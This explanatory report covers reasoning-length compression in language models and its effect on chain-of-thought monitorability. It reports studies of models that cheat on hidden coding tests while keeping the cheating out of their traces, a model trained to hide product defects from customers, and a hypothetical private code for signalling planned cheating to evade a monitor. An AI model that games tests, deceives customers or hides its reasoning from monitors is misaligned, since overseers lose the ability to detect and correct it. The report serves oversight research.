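Another approach is to state a number of tokens in the prompt and reward the model for keeping to it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a model called L1 this way in 2025. Its reward for a correct answer fell in proportion to the gap between the requested length and the actual one. A model rewarded for matching an exact length has to pad its reasoning when asked for 4,000 tokens on an easy question, so a second version of L1 treated the number as a maximum.

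Developers can also impose the same limit on every question during training. Rakotonirina and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-8B, using a score that averages accuracy over a range of token limits and counts an answer as wrong if it runs over the limit:

| Method | MATH-500 | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.7 | 68.6 | 75.8 | 69.4 |
| Limit lowered from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens | 89.1 | 75.1 | 69.8 | 61.0 |
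| Penalty based on the group's shortest and longest responses | 91.9 | 77.4 | 61.0 | 58.3 |
| Penalty after the first right answer | 90.3 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 68.8 |
| Reasoning switched off | 81.3 | 21.9 | 16.0 | 40.8 |

The methods in the second and third rows raised the score on MATH-500 but lowered it on the 2025 AIME and GPQA-Diamond, even though the score already rewards short answers. The penalty applied after the first right answer avoided most of that loss. Comparisons between rows are more reliable here than the scores themselves, because the score as defined can't exceed ordinary accuracy, but the original model averaged 71.6 over all seven tests with an accuracy of 69.9%.

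Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out that a model that meets its token budget may only have stopped sooner, rather than learned to reason more efficiently. They compared pairs of runs on the same question after equal amounts of reasoning. To control reasoning length, they stated a token limit in the prompt for Qwen3-14B and used the effort settings of the gpt-oss models. Suppose one model stops at 1,000 tokens and another continues to 5,000. If both would be right equally often when forced to answer at token 1,000, the first model saved tokens by stopping before it could improve its answer.

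### Stopping a trace early

A stopping rule ends the reasoning trace when some signal suggests that the answer is ready, without changing the model. One such signal is a provisional answer that stays the same over several steps. In Caldarella and colleagues' test, the model was made to give an answer at each step, and stopping once that answer had stayed the same for five steps nearly halved the number of steps and lowered accuracy by about two points. The rule can stop a model just before it would have corrected a wrong answer, which is most likely on hard problems.

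Another signal is the model's own confidence that it should stop. Huang and colleagues tested this on the same 100 MATH-500 problems, using a version of their search that examined the eight most likely next tokens at each point. Ordinary sampling used an average of 3,126 reasoning tokens and got 84% of the problems right. Ending a trace as soon as the end marker appeared among the eight tokens cut the average to 1,712, but accuracy fell to 79%. Requiring the marker to be in the top four used 2,176 tokens and raised accuracy to 89%. Because a slightly stricter rule made the difference between losing and gaining accuracy, a developer would need to tune the threshold for each model and kind of task.

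Running several partial traces at once also takes computation that the final token count doesn't include. Huang and colleagues therefore mixed the short traces from their search into reinforcement learning, so the model could learn to write them without the search. They report that this improved accuracy and conciseness on six mathematics tests.

### Skipping the reasoning altogether

Skipping the reasoning trace entirely saves the most tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can skip it on easy prompts, and a separate program called a router can make that choice before a request reaches a model. In the comparison above, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off nearly matched the original model's score on MATH-500 but fell from 75.8 to 16.0 on the 2025 AIME. The value of skipping the trace therefore depends almost entirely on identifying the hard questions.

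Suppose a company gets 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Its model answers 95% of the easy ones correctly with or without reasoning, but 70% of the hard ones with reasoning and 20% without. A perfect router would skip reasoning on the 900 easy questions without losing accuracy. A router that mistook 20 of the hard questions for easy ones would lower accuracy on the hard questions from 70% to 60%, though overall accuracy would fall only from 92.5% to 91.5%. A monitor would also have no reasoning trace to check for what went wrong on those 20 questions.

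### What compression removes

Bakker and Anwar tested how shortening a model's reasoning affects how well a reader can monitor it. They trained gpt-oss-120b on science questions with a length penalty that applied only when all eight responses to a question were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated each trace from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and legibility (whether a person could follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a trace must do well on both to score highly.

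After 200 steps of this training, the score fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The score measures how complete the explanation was, not whether a monitor would have caught any misbehaviour.

In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues cut the median trace from 886 tokens to 256. Accuracy stayed about the same (45% before, 46% after) and so did legibility, but coverage fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the answers were no worse, most of the deleted text was padding, but some of it could have helped a reader follow the reasoning.

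### Rewarding traces that carry information

Bakker and Anwar then tried to restore what compression had removed by rewarding mutual information. This is the amount that reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, for someone who already knows the prompt. To estimate it, they have the model write $n$ traces and outputs for the same prompt $x$. For each output $o_i$, they compare its probability after its own trace $z_i$ with its average probability after all $n$ traces:

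$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\ln\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)}.$$

The probabilities $\pi$ come from the model itself, and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are four traces, and an output has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% after each of the others. The average is 35%, so the logarithm is $\ln(0.80/0.35) = 0.83$. If the output is equally likely after all four, the logarithm is zero, because knowing the trace doesn't help predict the output.

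The method has two safeguards. First, the most informative quarter of the traces for each prompt all get the same reward, which concentrates the training on the others. Second, a penalty discourages the model from changing which output follows a given trace. Without it, the model could earn the reward by inventing a private code, such as starting with "Okay" when it plans to cheat and "Right" when it doesn't. The method uses no monitor, so unlike training that punishes bad thoughts, it doesn't teach the model to evade a particular monitor.

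This training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42% and kept 82%, and on AIME it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also rated the GPQA-Diamond traces, and their ratings showed similar gains. But a plain reward for writing more tokens performed comparably here, so some of the recovery may come from restoring text.

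Length explains much less in the other experiments. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but not the hidden ones, and to keep its cheating out of the trace:

| Training | Average trace, tokens | Responses that cheated | Cheating caught | Other responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 233 | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
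| Reward for information | 237 | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all responses to 62% with the length reward and 17% with the information reward. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained. The model had begun to write traces that led it to correct code.

In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers. The information reward cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The traces stayed about 120 tokens long. Rewarding length made the traces three times as long but left the catch rate at 38.8%.

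The reward also made traces shorter and more informative in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, a monitor read partial traces and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the average trace shrank from 482 tokens to 429.

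Anwar and colleagues showed that a trace must contain information about the output to help a monitor, but that this information isn't enough for oversight. The monitor may be unable to interpret the trace, for instance. The reward also can't reveal an influence that acts the same way every time. In the roofing example, the model nearly always chose firm B because of the manager's remark, so mentioning the remark would hardly make the choice more predictable and would earn almost no reward.

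Bakker and Anwar say it is not yet clear how well the gains would survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. Extending the method to agents would also take a lot of computation, because it compares many alternative continuations and an agent's task can have many steps.

### Do shorter traces always hide more?

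Several other studies also found that compression does harm. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested six open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters and reported that compression made them more deceptive, while longer explanations made them less likely to get past a monitor. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), compression sometimes lowered safety, by up to 10 percentage points, but improved other aspects of trustworthiness. Accuracy tests did not reliably reveal these changes.

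A model made to write shorter reasoning may also behave differently, which makes it hard to tell how much the missing text matters. *OwlSight* (2026) avoids this problem by editing finished traces. It removed redundant reasoning but kept the answers and the main logical steps, and its monitor's score fell from 69.6 to 65.5 out of 100. The models' behaviour was identical in both cases, so some of the text that looked redundant had helped the monitor.

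Feron and a co-author found the opposite when they tested whether models disclosed that they had followed a hint. The more their length penalty shortened a model's traces on mathematics, the more often the model disclosed that its answer depended on the hint. This held for Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Shorter traces already disclosed this more often, but at the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after they accounted for the change in length. They don't know what caused it.

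Their result conflicts with an earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, which reported that a length penalty reduced faithfulness. Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. The earlier paper searched for words such as "professor", so a trace that mentioned the professor's view counted as faithful even if it then claimed to ignore that view. Feron and the co-author counted only traces that used the hint as a reason for the answer. When they repeated the keyword search, they got results close to the earlier paper's.

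Their finding is compatible with Bakker and Anwar's, because admitting to a hint takes one sentence while writing out the work on a science problem takes many. A model under pressure to be brief might write "the professor says C" because it is the shortest available justification, yet skip half the steps of a calculation. Developers should therefore test whether shortened reasoning still discloses hints and whether it still includes the steps behind an answer.

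*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning traces easier to monitor even when that isn't a training goal. It also reports that allowing longer responses during this training may reduce that benefit, even when it improves performance.

### Paying for evidence

Anwar and colleagues' earlier experiment gives some idea of what a developer gains by keeping more text. The last column applies GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens to the average trace lengths, purely as an illustration:

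| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens | Monitorability, 0 to 1 | Reasoning cost, one million responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 1,221 | 0.92 | $61,050 |
| Compressed | 46% | 316 | 0.80 | $15,800 |
| Partly restored | 47% | 448 | 0.86 | $22,400 |
| Mostly restored | 46% | 886 | 0.90 | $44,300 |

Restoring the first half of the lost monitorability takes 132 more tokens per response, but raising it from 0.86 to 0.90 takes another 438. Accepting longer responses to recover the remaining evidence is a version of the "monitorability tax" that Guan and colleagues describe.

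Accuracy is nearly the same in all four rows, so a customer comparing test scores and prices would choose the compressed model. The fuller trace mainly helps whoever monitors the model for misbehavior. A developer under pressure to lower prices has a reason to compress the reasoning, and may not notice that the model has become harder to monitor without measuring monitorability separately.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company put no direct optimisation pressure on the traces of those models, partly so that others could monitor them. This avoids one way of damaging traces, but a length penalty could still teach models to leave out steps a monitor needs, even if the developer never grades what they write in their traces.

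The November 2026 study co-authored by Pachocki calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the company's structured arguments that its systems are safe enough. If those arguments rely on reasoning traces, compressing the traces weakens the arguments as well as reducing costs. But a developer can vary the length of the trace by request. It makes sense to save tokens on trivia questions, where a wrong answer does little damage, and to pay for a fuller trace when an agent can delete files or send money, because its mistakes could do a great deal.
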